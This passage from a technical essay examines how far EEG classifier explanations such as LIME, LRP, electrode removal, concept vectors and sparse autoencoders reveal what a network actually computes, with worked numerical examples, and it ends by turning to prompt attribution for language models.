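To test the suspicion, Meyer zu Bexten and colleagues chose five electrodes on the left that might pick up activity from the face area (T9, T7, FT7, FC5 and C5) and the matching five on the right. They then trained 20 new networks in each of three conditions:

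| Electrodes available | Mean balanced accuracy | Median |
|---|---|---|
| All | 66.4% | 73.6% |
| Only the ten suspect electrodes | 63.5% | not reported |
| All except the ten | 58.4% | 53.0% |

Accuracy was significantly lower without the ten electrodes than with all of them (p = 0.028). With the ten alone, it was only 2.9 percentage points lower than with the full set, which is less than the standard error of that difference (about 3.7 points, given the spread between runs).

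With all the electrodes, at least half the runs reached about 74%. Without the ten suspect electrodes, half the runs scored 53% or less, yet the mean was 58.4%, so a few runs must have done much better. The published quartiles imply that the best five runs averaged at least about 67%. Fewer runs succeeded without the suspect electrodes, but some still did, so the other electrodes also contain useful information about the task.

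The team didn't try removing ten other electrodes, so it is unclear how much of the drop comes from losing these ten in particular. The suspect group also includes C5 and C6, which are next to C3 and C4, so removing the group may discard some of the hand signal. The team left the electrodes nearest the eyes in place, so this experiment doesn't test the explanation of the unsuccessful runs.

Retraining shows what information the data contain, but not what the original network used. Suppose T7 and C3 carry the same signal, and the original network uses only C3. A new network trained only on T7 will do just as well, although the original ignored T7. A new network trained without T7 will also do just as well, even if the original had relied on T7. The ten electrodes clearly contain enough information for many networks to succeed in the first experiment, but a successful network from that experiment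 could still have relied on other electrodes.

### Removing electrodes from the trained network

To find out what a trained network depends on, a researcher has to change its input without retraining it. Meyer zu Bexten and colleagues did this with their best fine-tuned run. They replaced electrodes with a neutral value one after another, starting with the most relevant, and measured how far the output moved towards the other hand:

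score = average over trials of [ sign(f₀) × Σ (f₀ − fₛ) ] / 11

f₀ is the network's original output, which is positive for one hand and negative for the other, and fₛ is the output after s removals. The sum runs over ten removals and is divided by 11 because the original input counts as a step. If the first removal lowers a positive output by 0.5 and the other nine don't change it, the score is 10 × 0.5/11 = 0.45.

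| Order of removal | LRP | Gradient × input |
|---|---|---|
| Each trial's own map | 0.804 | 0.340 |
| One averaged map for all trials | 0.393 | 0.096 |

Gradient × input, a simpler method, multiplies each input value by the network's gradient. Removing electrodes in random order scored 0.052, so both LRP maps were far better than chance at identifying electrodes that this network depends on.

The averaged map, the kind a reader sees in a paper, scored half as high as the maps of single trials. Part of the gap may come from ranking the electrodes differently. For single trials, the team removed the electrodes that most supported the network's answer, but for the averaged map it ignored whether the relevance was positive or negative. Results also varied a lot between trials, with a standard deviation of 0.815 for the averaged map.

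The team ran this test only on the successful network. The claim that the unsuccessful networks relied on electrodes near the eyes therefore rests on their maps and the statistics calculated from them.

### Sign flips and ambiguous maps

The maps were also puzzling because two runs on the same task often produced nearly the same pattern with every sign reversed. Electrodes with positive relevance in one run had negative relevance in the other. This also happened in the heartbeat task. The team focused on the size of the relevance, which was more consistent.

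One possible cause is averaging over trials from both categories. Suppose an electrode has a relevance of +0.3 whenever the network outputs "right" and −0.3 whenever it outputs "left". Its average relevance is +0.06 if the network outputs "right" on 60% of trials, and −0.06 if it does so on 40%. Two networks could therefore use the electrode in the same way and still have opposite maps, because one outputs "right" slightly more often and the other outputs "left" slightly more often.

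If this is the cause, averaging could also erase important electrodes, as it did for C3 in the earlier LIME example. The team could avoid both problems by reversing the relevance on trials where the network's output is negative before averaging. It already reversed relevance this way when ranking electrodes for single trials.

Meyer zu Bexten and colleagues warn that LRP maps of EEG are hard to interpret and that judging them by eye is prone to subjective bias. For example, they trained LaBraM to predict whether people in virtual reality felt high or low arousal (excitement), and it reached a balanced accuracy of about 55%. The maps repeatedly highlighted electrodes at the top of the head, over areas involved in movement. This could reflect a readiness to move that comes with arousal, or just the thumb movements participants made to report their feelings.

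The team thinks readiness is the more likely explanation, because the same electrodes didn't stand out when the network predicted whether feelings were positive or negative, even though people also reported this with their thumbs. But thumb movements would produce the same difference if people moved their thumbs more when they were excited. The maps for positive and negative feelings mostly highlighted electrodes near face and neck muscles, and the team drew no conclusion from them.

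Knowing which frequencies are relevant would remove some of the ambiguity. *EEG-PRISM* (Shama, Amornsirikul and Venkataraman, 2026) treats the conversion from frequencies to voltages as an extra layer in front of the network and passes the relevance back through it. In simulations, the method recovered the relevant frequencies almost perfectly. In the fist task, relevance at 9–13 Hz would fit the motor rhythm that weakens over the hemisphere opposite the hand, while relevance at the very lowest frequencies would fit a lasting shift in gaze.

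The LRP map was still useful because it showed relevance at the temporal electrodes, which gave the team a reason to doubt the network. The accuracy of 75% would not have done so, since it is normal for this kind of task. The map could not show whether the doubt was justified, and even after the retraining and removal tests, it is unclear whether the signal came from the eyes, the face area or the hand area. Recording people's gaze with an eye tracker, or showing the cue in the centre of the screen, would do more to answer that than another map.

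## Can inputs and outputs alone reveal an internal mechanism?

Suppose an eye tracker ruled out gaze, and a fist network did respond to the motor rhythm over the two hand areas. We still wouldn't know what the network computes between the electrodes and the output, which is the subject of the mechanism link. LIME can't show this, because it uses only the classifier's outputs on altered recordings. If two networks give the same output for every possible recording, LIME gives them identical scores when it uses the same random copies. With different copies, the scores differ only as much as they would between two runs on one network.

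Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, call two networks functionally equivalent if they give the same output for every input. They argue that an attribution method should give such networks identical scores, since training can arrive at different weights that produce the same function. This requirement is sensible if the aim is to divide credit for the output among the inputs. But a method that meets it cannot be used to determine which of two equivalent mechanisms a network uses.

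### Two networks with one map

Let L be the power of the motor rhythm at C3, on the left, and R the power at C4, on the right. Imagining a right-hand movement lowers L more than R, so a network can classify trials by the difference. Networks A and B both output:

P(right hand) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(R − L)/5))

Network A carries L and R in separate units through its middle layers and subtracts L from R in its last layer. Network B subtracts L from R in its first layer, so a single unit holds R − L and no unit inside B holds L or R alone.

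The table shows the four copies LIME can make of a right-hand trial with L = 4 and R = 9. When LIME removes an electrode, it replaces that electrode's value with its resting power of 10.

| Electrodes kept | A carries | B carries | Output of both networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| C3 and C4 | 4 and 9 | 5 | 0.73 |
| C3 only | 4 and 10 | 6 | 0.77 |
| C4 only | 10 and 9 | −1 | 0.45 |
| Neither | 10 and 10 | 0 | 0.50 |

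If all copies count equally, C3 scores 0.27 and C4 scores −0.04 for both networks. Other weights would change the scores, but in the same way for A and B. Both networks also give the same surrogate R-squared and the same result on any test that removes or shuffles electrodes.

The networks differ when we change their internal values. In A, we can change the left unit from 4 to 10 and leave the right unit alone, and the output falls to 0.45. B has no left unit. Changing its 5 to −1 gives the same output, but that change could represent a rise of 6 on the left or a fall of 6 on the right. Therefore, only A measures the power on each side and then compares them.

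A method that inspects the first layer could tell A and B apart, because L and R feed into the same unit there in B but not in A. *Explaining Explanations* (2020) criticises one such method, used to detect interactions between inputs, because it may pick up unimportant aspects of a model's structure. But if we are making a claim about mechanism, we want to know that structure.

Reading the internals isn't always enough either. Layer-wise relevance propagation in its basic form gives +9 to C4 and −4 to C3 in both networks, although it passes through different units on the way. (Sundararajan and colleagues point out that this method can give different scores to equivalent networks in other cases.)

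Two trained networks will rarely agree on every possible recording, but LIME will give them the same explanation if they agree on the altered copies it uses. Good performance also doesn't guarantee a particular internal form. Braun, Grant and Saxe (2026), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, analysed two-layer linear networks and found that the same function can come with different internal representations, and similar representations with different functions. Robustness to noise in the network's weights tied the representations to the task, but low error on new data and robustness to input noise did not.

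Sometimes a network's design alone answers a question about its mechanism. In the two-hemisphere emotion study, the branches stay separate until the last two layers, so the network can't subtract F3 from F4 any earlier. The LIME maps add no information about this.

### What behaviour can rule out

The best argument that inputs and outputs can reveal a mechanism is that behaviour limits which mechanisms are possible. If the output never changes when the signal from electrode C3 changes, the classifier isn't using a mechanism that needs C3. More generally, according to *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (2023), two networks whose outputs differ must have different representations at some layer, unless the final classification layer accounts for the whole difference.

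A researcher can rule out quite a lot this way. For A and B, three simple tests would give:

| Change to the input | Effect on P(right hand) | What the result rules out |
|---|---|---|
| Raise L only | Falls | The network ignores C3 |
| Raise L and R by 3 | Stays at 0.73 | It uses a threshold on L alone, or the ratio R/L |
| Swap L and R | Falls from 0.73 to 0.27 | It has a built-in preference for one hand |

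These results strongly suggest that the network compares by subtraction. They can't show where in the network the subtraction happens, because A and B give the same result on every such test.

If changing an input doesn't change the output, that may rule out the input only for the trials tested. The earlier classifier responds to a drop in rhythm at C3 or C1, so removing the drop at C3 doesn't change its output on trials where both electrodes show the drop, but it does on trials where only C3 shows it. To rule out C3 altogether, the researcher has to vary it while also varying the electrodes that could substitute for it.

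If the researcher changes only the strength of the 9–13 Hz rhythm at C3, an unchanged output doesn't show whether the network responds to slow voltage shifts from the eyes. Even if no change to the input affects the output, the network may still calculate the power at C3 internally without using it to produce the output.

LIME's scores provide much less evidence than the classifier's full behaviour. Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, ask what one explanation adds for someone who already knows the prediction. They start with all the functions the classifier could be, keep those that give the observed prediction, then keep only those that also give the observed explanation. The explanation is informative if this last step narrows the possible predictions on other inputs.

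If the classifier could be any differentiable function, they prove that its gradient at one trial is not informative in this sense. Whatever the slope there, the function can bend immediately afterwards and take any shape elsewhere. They list LIME among the methods that compute variants of the gradient, but their proof applies directly only to explanations that can be derived from the gradient itself. Ordinary LIME can't be, because it uses a wide neighbourhood around the trial.

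The gradient becomes informative if we know the function is smooth enough. Suppose the output's slope with respect to power at C3 is −0.05 at the trial, and we know this slope can't change by more than 0.01 per unit of power. Raising the power by 2 must then lower the output by between 0.08 and 0.12. Without this limit, the output could rise instead. Researchers who use LIME on EEG networks could estimate such a limit, which would make their scores easier to interpret.

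### The impossibility theorems

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove a related result about how the output responds when one input changes near a trial. It covers attribution methods with two properties:

- Completeness: the scores add up to the model's output minus its average output over a set of baseline inputs.
- Linearity: if the model is a sum of separate functions, one for each input, then each input's score depends only on its own function.

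SHAP and Integrated Gradients have both properties. The theorem assumes that inputs can vary continuously around the trial and that some baseline values lie outside the neighbourhood of interest. It also assumes that the class of possible models is rich enough to include functions that combine the behaviour in question near the trial with straight-line pieces further away. Moderately sized neural networks usually meet this last condition.

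Suppose two classifiers take only the power at C3 as input. Both output 0.7 at the observed power of 4 and 0.5 at the baseline, the resting power of 10. Near 4, the first classifier's output rises with power and the second's falls. Completeness requires a score of 0.7 − 0.5 = 0.2 for both, so we can't tell from the score whether the output would rise or fall if C3's power rose slightly.

The theorem extends this to any pair of local behaviours and any rule for reading the scores. If a rule is guaranteed to recognise one behaviour at least 80% of the time, it can't be guaranteed to recognise the other more than 20% of the time, which is no better than guessing at random without the scores.

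The theorem doesn't cover LIME, which is not complete and linear in general, but the one-input example still applies. If LIME replaces C3's power with 10 and uses no penalty, its coefficient is also 0.7 − 0.5 = 0.2 for both classifiers. The weakness comes from comparing the trial with a distant value, which LIME does whenever its substitute signal is far from the recorded one.

These are worst-case results, and the scores could be more reliable for a typical trained network. To check, Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten networks on each of eight datasets and changed a feature by up to 10% of its range. They tested whether the scores predicted the direction of the output's change, and whether they identified the features to which the output was most sensitive. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to random guessing in almost every case. A version of LIME that adds a little noise to the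 input did much better than guessing on some of the tabular tasks, but about as badly as the other methods on images. An EEG network that receives thousands of frequency bins seems closer to the image case.

People can also build classifiers for which LIME gives a misleading account.

None of this prevents a researcher from learning about a classifier's behaviour by asking it a narrow question directly. Suppose we want to know whether the output changes by at least ε when one input changes by up to δ. If the output can't change faster than L per unit of input (here L is a limit on steepness, not left power), Bilodeau and colleagues give the chance that n random queries detect the change as:

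1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))ⁿ

With ε = 0.01, δ = 0.05 and L = 1, five queries detect a change in the output 92% of the time. A change that appears only at the edge of the range occupies half as much of the range, so eleven queries would be safer. There are no false alarms, because no query can show a change if the output is constant. The same limit on steepness would not solve the problem for SHAP or Integrated Gradients, so the improvement comes from querying the classifier directly.

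The number of queries needed rises steeply with the number of inputs that vary together. For ten inputs, Bilodeau and colleagues estimate roughly 20,000 queries for a detection rate above 90%. At the same rate, 21 electrodes would take about 520 million. It is therefore much more practical to ask about C3 alone, or about the left and right motor clusters as two features, than about the whole head. But the answer would describe behaviour, and it would again be the same for A and B.

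### Does looking inside single out one mechanism?

Inputs and outputs alone do not always reveal an internal mechanism. Researchers often explain a network by finding a circuit, a subset of its parts that reproduces the behaviour by itself, and then interpreting what each part computes. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) examined networks small enough that they could list every candidate explanation. They found that several circuits could reproduce the same behaviour, and that a single circuit could have several valid interpretations.

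*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) gives a minimal example, restated here for EEG. Suppose two internal units each switch on when the rhythm drops at C3, and the network outputs "right hand" if either is on. A circuit with only the first unit reproduces every output, and so does a circuit with only the second. Preferring the simplest circuit doesn't decide between them, because the units are interchangeable and the circuits are equally simple.

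More interventions solve the problem in this case. If we switch on the first unit during a trial with no drop, the network outputs "right hand". Under a circuit that contains only the second unit, the output would not change, so that circuit is wrong. The same test on the second unit rules out the circuit that contains only the first. Only the circuit with both units remains. When at least one candidate explanation is exactly right, adding tests can only narrow the set of remaining candidates. In a large network, however, the researcher may not know which interventions would distinguish the candidates.

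Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, found evidence of similar duplication in language models. The study used two-step questions, such as one that leads from *The Lion King* to Simba and then to Scar. Overwriting 12 neurons with their values from the first step alone often made a model prefer the intermediate answer, Simba. This happened for 28 combinations of model and question, and in 17 of them, two non-overlapping groups of neurons could each produce the switch. Such alternatives were more common when the model was less confident (13 of 15 cases, against 4 of 13), though Yavuz chose the confidence cut-off after seeing some of the results.

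Another reply is that different circuits may describe the same mechanism. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) extracted 75 circuits from five language models that were copying words from earlier in a text. The circuits for common and rare words looked different but worked about equally well when the team swapped them. In all but the smallest model, a core shared by most of the circuits recovered at least 99% of their performance. The team's tests did detect a difference in small models where two rules relied on different parts.

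This reply doesn't cover every case. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026), which varied seven choices in the analysis, found circuits that were not interchangeable. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) proves that circuits with little overlap can reproduce the same behaviour almost equally well. A large network has so many possible subsets of connections that some add up to nearly the same result, and a small discrepancy doesn't change the network's answer if the margin is clear.

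Researchers also disagree about whether an explanation's uniqueness matters. Ayonrinde and Jaburi hold that networks contain explanations that researchers can extract, which suggests that there is something definite to find. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* takes the more pragmatic view that the right explanation depends on the questions it has to answer. On that view, researchers should report all the explanations their evidence fits. Researchers who take the first view have reason to do the same, because evidence that fits two algorithms equally well can't show which one the network runs.

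Even the description of network A isn't unique. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) notes that re-expressing a circuit's internal values in different coordinates doesn't make the circuit less faithful. We said that A carries 4 and 9, the power on each side. We could equally say that it carries a total of 13 and a difference of 5, and that the last layer uses only the difference. Both descriptions are correct, and we can work out the power on each side from either one. We can't do that from B's single value of 5, so A and B differ whichever description of A we use.

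## Which tests connect an electrode map to the network's computation?

To tell networks A and B apart, a researcher has to measure or change values inside them. But the electrode map may already be wrong before that step, so it makes sense to test the explanation method on its own first, then the effect of removing electrodes, and finally the network's internal values.

### Planted answers

Researchers who simulate an EEG recording know where the signal is, so they can check whether an explanation method finds it. Sujatha Ravindran and Contreras-Vidal (2023) tested twelve methods this way in *An empirical comparison of deep learning explainability approaches for EEG*. They placed signals at chosen points in a model brain, calculated the voltages at 62 electrodes, added noise and trained convolutional networks on the result. In one task, the two categories differed only in whether the source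 was in the left or right hemisphere. The other tasks tested timing and frequency.

Two further tests recomputed each explanation, one after randomising the labels and the other after randomising the network's weights. A map that describes what the network learned should change a lot in both cases.

On the left-right task, ScoreCAM, GradCAM++ and FullGrad matched the true map closely, but their maps stayed similar after either kind of randomisation. They could therefore produce a convincing lateralised map for a network that had learned nothing. Saliency, which maps the gradient and was the most common method in the reviewed EEG papers, had the same fault.

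DeepLift and layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) did well on all three tasks. DeepLift compares the network's activations with those for a reference input, here all zeros. Input × gradient also did well, but this is hardly separate evidence, because the form of LRP tested gives nearly the same scores in networks of this kind. GradCAM located the sources most accurately and passed the randomisation checks, but it was poor at timing and got worse faster as noise increased.

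This study covered only methods that work through the network's internals, so it did not include LIME. Wilming and colleagues did test LIME with planted answers, but on small images, and it ranked informative pixels only slightly better than chance.

The benchmark's true map shows where the signal reaches the scalp, not what the network uses. If a network relied only on C3, a faithful map would highlight C3 alone and score lower, because volume conduction carries the signal to every electrode. A map that correctly highlighted a suppressor would also score lower. The simulated recordings also contained no eye or muscle signals.

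An unstable method can pass the randomisation checks by accident. Suppose LIME's maps of a trained network and a randomised one correlate at 0.1, which is low enough to look like a pass. If two LIME runs on the same trained network correlate at only 0.15, the trained and randomised maps differ mostly because of sampling noise. Anyone who runs this check on LIME should report both correlations.

### Removing electrodes, with and without retraining

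As in the fist experiments, removing electrodes without retraining tests the trained network itself, while retraining tests how much information the other electrodes hold. Doing both for the same electrodes is more informative than either alone:

| Loss of accuracy without retraining | Loss with retraining | Likely meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Large | Large | The network needs these electrodes, and the others can't replace them |
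| Large | Small | The network needs them or reacts badly to the substitute signal, but other electrodes carry the same information |
| Small | Small | The network can do without them |
| Small | Large | Retraining probably went badly, since the original network shows that good accuracy is possible without them |

For a test of lateralisation, the substitute signal can even determine which hand's trials go wrong. Networks A and B classify trials by the power at C4 minus the power at C3. Suppose the powers at C3 and C4 are 4 and 9 on a right-hand trial, and 9 and 4 on a left-hand trial. Replacing only C3 gives:

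| Value used for C3 | P(right hand) on the right-hand trial | P(right hand) on the left-hand trial | Trial now misclassified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded value | 0.73 | 0.27 | Neither |
| Resting power (10) | 0.45 | 0.23 | Right hand |
| Zero | 0.86 | 0.69 | Left hand |

C3 seems to matter for the right hand with the resting value, in line with the textbook account, but for the left hand with zero, which acts as an extreme drop in the rhythm for these networks.

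### Foundation models and imagined movement

In *Beyond Accuracy*, Širca, Alimardani and colleagues (2026) tested six EEG foundation models, which are large networks pretrained on unlabelled recordings and then adapted to a task, and EEGNet, a small convolutional network without pretraining. They adapted the networks to ten datasets and tested them on new people, then removed electrodes without retraining. They left one model, BIOT, out of the removal tests because it had failed to learn most of the tasks.

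Four of the models accept any set of electrodes, so the team could delete an electrode from the input as well as set it to zero. In a Korea University dataset, 54 people imagined moving the left or right hand. The team took away 30 of the 62 electrodes, keeping C3 and C4:

| Network | Change in accuracy, electrodes set to zero | Change in accuracy, electrodes deleted |
|---|---|---|
| NeuroRVQ | −12.4 points | −2.6 points |
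| BrainOmni | −8.4 points | −0.4 points |
| LaBraM | −6.9 points | −2.5 points |
| REVE | −2.6 points | −1.5 points |

BrainOmni's performance barely fell when these electrodes were left out, so nearly all of its 8.4-point drop came from replacing their signals with zeros. LIME could easily overstate the electrodes' importance in the same way if it used flat lines as the substitute. REVE may be less affected by zeros because its pretraining included dropping some electrodes.

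The team also compared two regions. The motor region covered the central strip, including C3 and C4, and the areas behind it on both sides. The control region covered the forehead and the back of the head. The table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points, after setting each region to zero. The PhysioNet task had four categories of imagined movement.

| Network | Korea University, motor | Korea University, control | PhysioNet, motor | PhysioNet, control |
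|---|---|---|---|---|
| CBraMod | −13.4 | −7.3 | −6.5 | −7.0 |
| EEGNet | −12.1 | −1.7 | −2.3 | −5.8 |
| NeuroRVQ | −6.9 | −3.6 | −2.7 | −7.8 |
| BrainOmni | −5.9 | −4.5 | −7.2 | −9.8 |
| REVE | −5.0 | −1.0 | −2.4 | −4.9 |
| LaBraM | −4.4 | −4.5 | −2.4 | −8.3 |

In the Korea University data, every network except LaBraM lost more accuracy without the motor region than without the control region. The difference was clearest for EEGNet. But the losses were modest for networks that started at 75% to 83% accuracy, where guessing would give 50%. Nearby electrodes such as FC3 and FC4 stayed in place and probably picked up some of the same rhythm through volume conduction. The motor region also has more electrodes than the control region, which could explain part of the difference.

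In the PhysioNet data, all six networks lost more without the control region. Širca and colleagues attribute this to eye movements and excluded these recordings from their analysis of maps. Their explanation fits the suspicion about LaBraM's fist maps in the same archive. But the control region includes electrodes over visual cortex as well as near the eyes, so the brain's response to the target on the screen could also explain the result. Zeroing the electrodes on the forehead and the back of the head separately would help distinguish the two explanations.

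A network could pass this test without a lateralised mechanism, because the team removed the left and right motor electrodes together. Their attribution maps, which used LRP or input × gradient, can't show whether the mechanism is lateralised either, because the team averaged the absolute scores over both hands and used only correct, confident trials. When the team replaced the motor region's signals with noise, relevance in NeuroRVQ and REVE moved to neighbouring electrodes, which shows how easily one electrode can stand in for another.

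Ma and Wang tested LIME against single-electrode masking, though not on motor imagery. On their depression task, LIME's ranking of 19 electrodes correlated with the effects of masking at about 0.95 for CBraMod and 0.84 to 0.93 for EEGMamba. Most of LIME's results on their hospital recordings were lower.

But a high correlation over the whole head doesn't validate a claim about left and right. The 19 electrodes form eight left-right pairs plus three on the midline. Suppose the two electrodes in each pair have neighbouring ranks. If LIME reversed the order within all eight pairs, the rank correlation would be:

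1 − 6 × 16 / (19 × 360) = 0.986

LIME would then rank the wrong side higher in every pair and still get an almost perfect score. A better check would test whether, in each pair, the side with the higher LIME score also has the larger masking effect.

### Present in the network, or used by it?

Removal tests can't show what happens between the electrodes and the output, so researchers often train a probe, a simple classifier that predicts a property from the network's internal activations. A successful probe shows that the activations contain information about that property, though the network may not use it.

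Širca and colleagues give an example of this from the Korea University data. They froze the pretrained NeuroRVQ network, so that its internal activations stayed the same, and trained two different output layers on top. The output layer that first averaged the activations over electrodes and time reached 50.1% accuracy, which is chance. The one that read each activation separately reached 73.9%. A probe of the first network would find plenty of information about which hand the person imagined moving that the network's output does not use.

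To show that the network uses a piece of information, a researcher has to change the internal activations that carry it, run the rest of the network, and see whether the output changes.

### Concept vectors

Madsen, Lehn-Schiøler and colleagues (2023), in *Concept-Based Explainability for an EEG Transformer Model*, used a method that goes further than a probe but stops short of an intervention. It has four steps:

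1. Collect recordings that show a concept, such as unusual alpha power in the right motor cortex, and random recordings for comparison.
2. Run both sets through the network and record the activations at one layer.
3. Train a linear classifier to separate the two sets. The direction that best separates them is the concept vector, v.
4. For each trial x in a category, calculate how fast the network's output for that category would change if the activations moved slightly along v:

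S(x) = ∇h(f(x)) · v

Here f(x) is the layer's activations, h is the rest of the network, and ∇h is the gradient of the output with respect to those activations. The concept's score is the share of trials for which S is positive. A score near 0.5 means the concept has no consistent effect.

The team applied this to a network based on BENDR, a pretrained EEG transformer. Despite the paper's title, the version they explained keeps BENDR's convolutional layers but leaves out the transformer layers. The network classified left-fist and right-fist trials with a balanced accuracy of 83%. For the left-fist category, the concept of alpha activity in the right motor and somatosensory cortex scored significantly above 0.5 at all five layers examined. The same concept on the left scored below 0.5 or showed no significant effect. The primary visual cortex had no significant effect on either side.

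This is more direct evidence of lateralised internal activity than a LIME map, but the effect may be in the wrong direction. According to the textbook account, alpha power on the right falls when someone moves the left fist. The team chose recordings in which an area's alpha power differed most from its average, whether higher or lower. Power can rise to many times its average but can't fall below zero, so most of these recordings probably show a rise. If so, the network associates left-fist movement with the expected side of the brain, but with a rise in alpha power instead of a fall. Testing separate concepts for high and low alpha power would settle which it is.

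The recordings are also the PhysioNet ones that Širca and colleagues set aside. Madsen and colleagues included a concept for eye movements, which scored below 0.5. But this is a weak test of whether the network follows gaze direction, because they took the concept from clinical recordings without separating left and right glances.

Concept scores would not distinguish networks A and B either. In both, raising the power at C4 always increases the probability of "right hand", so the concept "high power at C4" scores 1 and "high power at C3" scores 0. But the angle between the two concept vectors differs. The vectors are at right angles in A, which has separate units for the two powers, and point in opposite directions in B. A researcher who reported the angle as well as the scores could therefore learn something about the mechanism.

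### Sparse autoencoders

With concept vectors, the researcher has to think of the concepts beforehand. A sparse autoencoder instead looks for recurring patterns in the network's activations. Single units are often hard to interpret because a network can store more features than it has units, so each unit responds to a mixture. The autoencoder rewrites the activations a as a long list of features z, most of which are zero, and then tries to rebuild the original:

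z = TopK(W_enc(a − μ)/σ), â = W_dec z + b

μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of each activation. TopK keeps the k largest features and sets the rest to zero. Training adjusts W_enc, W_dec and b to make the rebuilt activations â as close as possible to the originals.

Lehn-Schiøler, Kjær and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of EEG Foundation Models via Sparse Autoencoders*, trained autoencoders on three networks that separate normal from abnormal clinical EEG: SleepFM, REVE and LaBraM. They first replaced one layer's activations with the autoencoder's reconstruction and let the rest of the network run. They measured performance by the probability that the network ranks a random abnormal recording above a random normal one, which fell by at most 0.017. The autoencoder's features therefore kept nearly everything the classification needed.

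They then changed selected features. For example, to make an abnormal recording look normal to the network, they took the features most closely aligned with a concept vector for abnormality and set them to their average values in normal recordings. They measured the result with two probes, one for abnormality and one for another concept, such as age. The change was selective if the first probe failed while the second still worked. They compared this with changing features in random order, which can also harm one probe more than the other. In some cases, they could not suppress age or abnormality without damaging the other.

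This method intervenes on the features but measures the effect with probes instead of the network's remaining layers. It therefore shows which features carry information about abnormality, but doesn't directly show that the network's own diagnosis depends on them. Testing that would require passing the altered activations through the remaining layers and recording the diagnosis. The study's concepts were abnormality, age, sex and medication, so it has no result on lateralisation.

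Naming a feature also needs care. In *From Perturbation Sensitivity to Sparse Autoencoder Feature Interpretation*, Cao, Li and Zhu (2026) tested the common argument that a feature represents alpha activity if removing the alpha band from the recording changes it. They tested all 27 combinations of three networks, three EEG datasets and three depths. On average, removing 8–12 Hz changed the features 7.33 times as much as removing 30–34 Hz.

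However, alpha is much stronger than activity at 30–34 Hz, so removing it changes the recording far more. When the team weakened the larger edit until both edits changed each recording equally, the ratio fell to 1.42, and in 8 of the 27 combinations it was no longer above 1. The features that responded most to alpha removal also correlated only weakly with alpha power in unaltered recordings (average absolute correlation 0.14, against 0.10 for comparison features).

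The same problem can affect a comparison of left and right electrodes. Suppose zeroing C4 removes 4% of a trial's total power and zeroing C3 removes 1%. A larger effect for C4 might only reflect the larger edit. Cao and colleagues' method would scale C4's change by √(1/4) = 0.5, so the researcher would halve the signal at C4 instead of removing it.

### Tests for the two-branch emotion network

The two-hemisphere emotion network suits several tests of this kind because a researcher can change either of its matching branches without changing the other. The tests below are proposals, and the paper by Freire-Obregón and colleagues reports none of them. My example is the claim that joy relies more on the right side.

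**Mirroring the electrodes** means giving each left electrode's spectrum to the right branch and each right electrode's spectrum to the left branch, without retraining. Predictions of left and right hand movements should then swap. Joy has no opposite emotion to swap with, so its predicted probability should fall on trials where it was high.

Mirroring the recording, which swaps its left and right signals, can show a difference that is not visible in the LIME map. Suppose the network's score for joy is 0.8 times a signal on the right plus 0.2 times the matching signal on the left. If both signals are 5, the score is 5 before and after mirroring. If the right signal is 8 and the left is 2, mirroring lowers the score from 6.8 to 3.2. If LIME replaces signals with zero, it will give the right signal more weight in both cases, but the two sides of the recording differ only in the second. An unchanged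 output would therefore be evidence against the claim that the network uses a lateralised brain signal.

One test is to **retrain the network on mirrored recordings**, training 20 networks from different random starting weights on the original recordings and 20 more on mirrored ones. If the map for joy reflects the recordings, the right side should usually score higher in the first group and the left side in the second. If each group splits about evenly, the side in the published map probably came from chance in training. By chance alone, a given side would score higher in 15 or more of 20 networks only 2% of the time. If the right side usually scores higher in both groups, something in the network's code or the analysis favours the right.

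A researcher can test each branch by replacing its final activations with those recorded on another trial, the donor, while the other branch processes the original trial. The branch's effect is the average drop in the predicted probability over many donors. For example, if the probability of joy is 0.60 on the original trial and averages 0.35 after right-branch swaps and 0.52 after left-branch swaps, the right branch's effect is 0.25 and the left's is 0.08.

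LIME's raw coefficients, added up over all the features in each branch, should give similar numbers if LIME uses the donor trials as its substitute signal. The scores on the published maps can't be used for this because they have been rescaled. If the left swap lowered the probability of joy as much as the right swap, the lateralised reading would be wrong for this network, whatever the map looked like.

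Combining halves of two trials could by itself change the network's output. A control would use donor trials for which the network also predicted joy. If these lower the probability of joy as much as other donors do, the drop comes from the mixing rather than from losing the signal for joy.

The branches don't interact before this point, so inserting the donor's activations has the same effect as feeding the donor's spectra to that branch. The swap therefore measures how much each side contributes, but doesn't show what a branch computes. To learn that, the team would have to change only part of a branch's activations, for instance along a concept vector for alpha power.

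The duplicated midline signals can serve as a baseline for swaps as well as for LIME scores. The test replaces only the left branch's copy of Fz with Fz from a donor trial, then only the right branch's copy, and measures the gap between the resulting changes in the probability of joy. If replacing F4 changes that probability more than replacing F3, but by no more than this gap, the map gives no reason to suspect a difference between the hemispheres. The 20 networks trained on the original recordings would supply 60 such gaps instead of three, enough for a usable baseline.

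A muscle signal that was consistently stronger on the right side of the face would pass all four tests. The tests can show that the network depends on a right-sided signal, but finding where that signal comes from would require separate checks of the recordings.

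## What follows for interpretability claims about large models?

Explanations of large language models need the same surrogate, dependence and mechanism links as an electrode map. Because there is no brain, a label link replaces the brain link. This link holds if the text or internal feature that drives the output means what the researcher says it means.

Suppose a model gives 1932 as the year a bridge opened, and removing the passage about the bridge from the prompt makes that answer much less likely. The model may have connected the year with the bridge, or it may have copied the only year in the prompt. The answer depends on the passage either way, but the label "used the fact about the bridge" is right only if the model connected the year with the bridge.

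### Surrogates over pieces of a prompt

LIME's closest relative for language models is ContextCite, which estimates which parts of a supplied text led a model to make a particular statement. Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *ContextCite*, describe a procedure that comes down to five steps:

1. Split the text into pieces, usually sentences.
2. Make shortened texts by deleting pieces at random, so that each piece has an even chance of staying.
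3. For each shortened text, calculate the probability p that the model would produce the original statement.
4. Convert the probabilities to log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), which have no upper or lower limit and so suit a weighted sum better.
5. Fit a weighted sum with the lasso, which sets weak coefficients to zero. Each piece's coefficient is its score.

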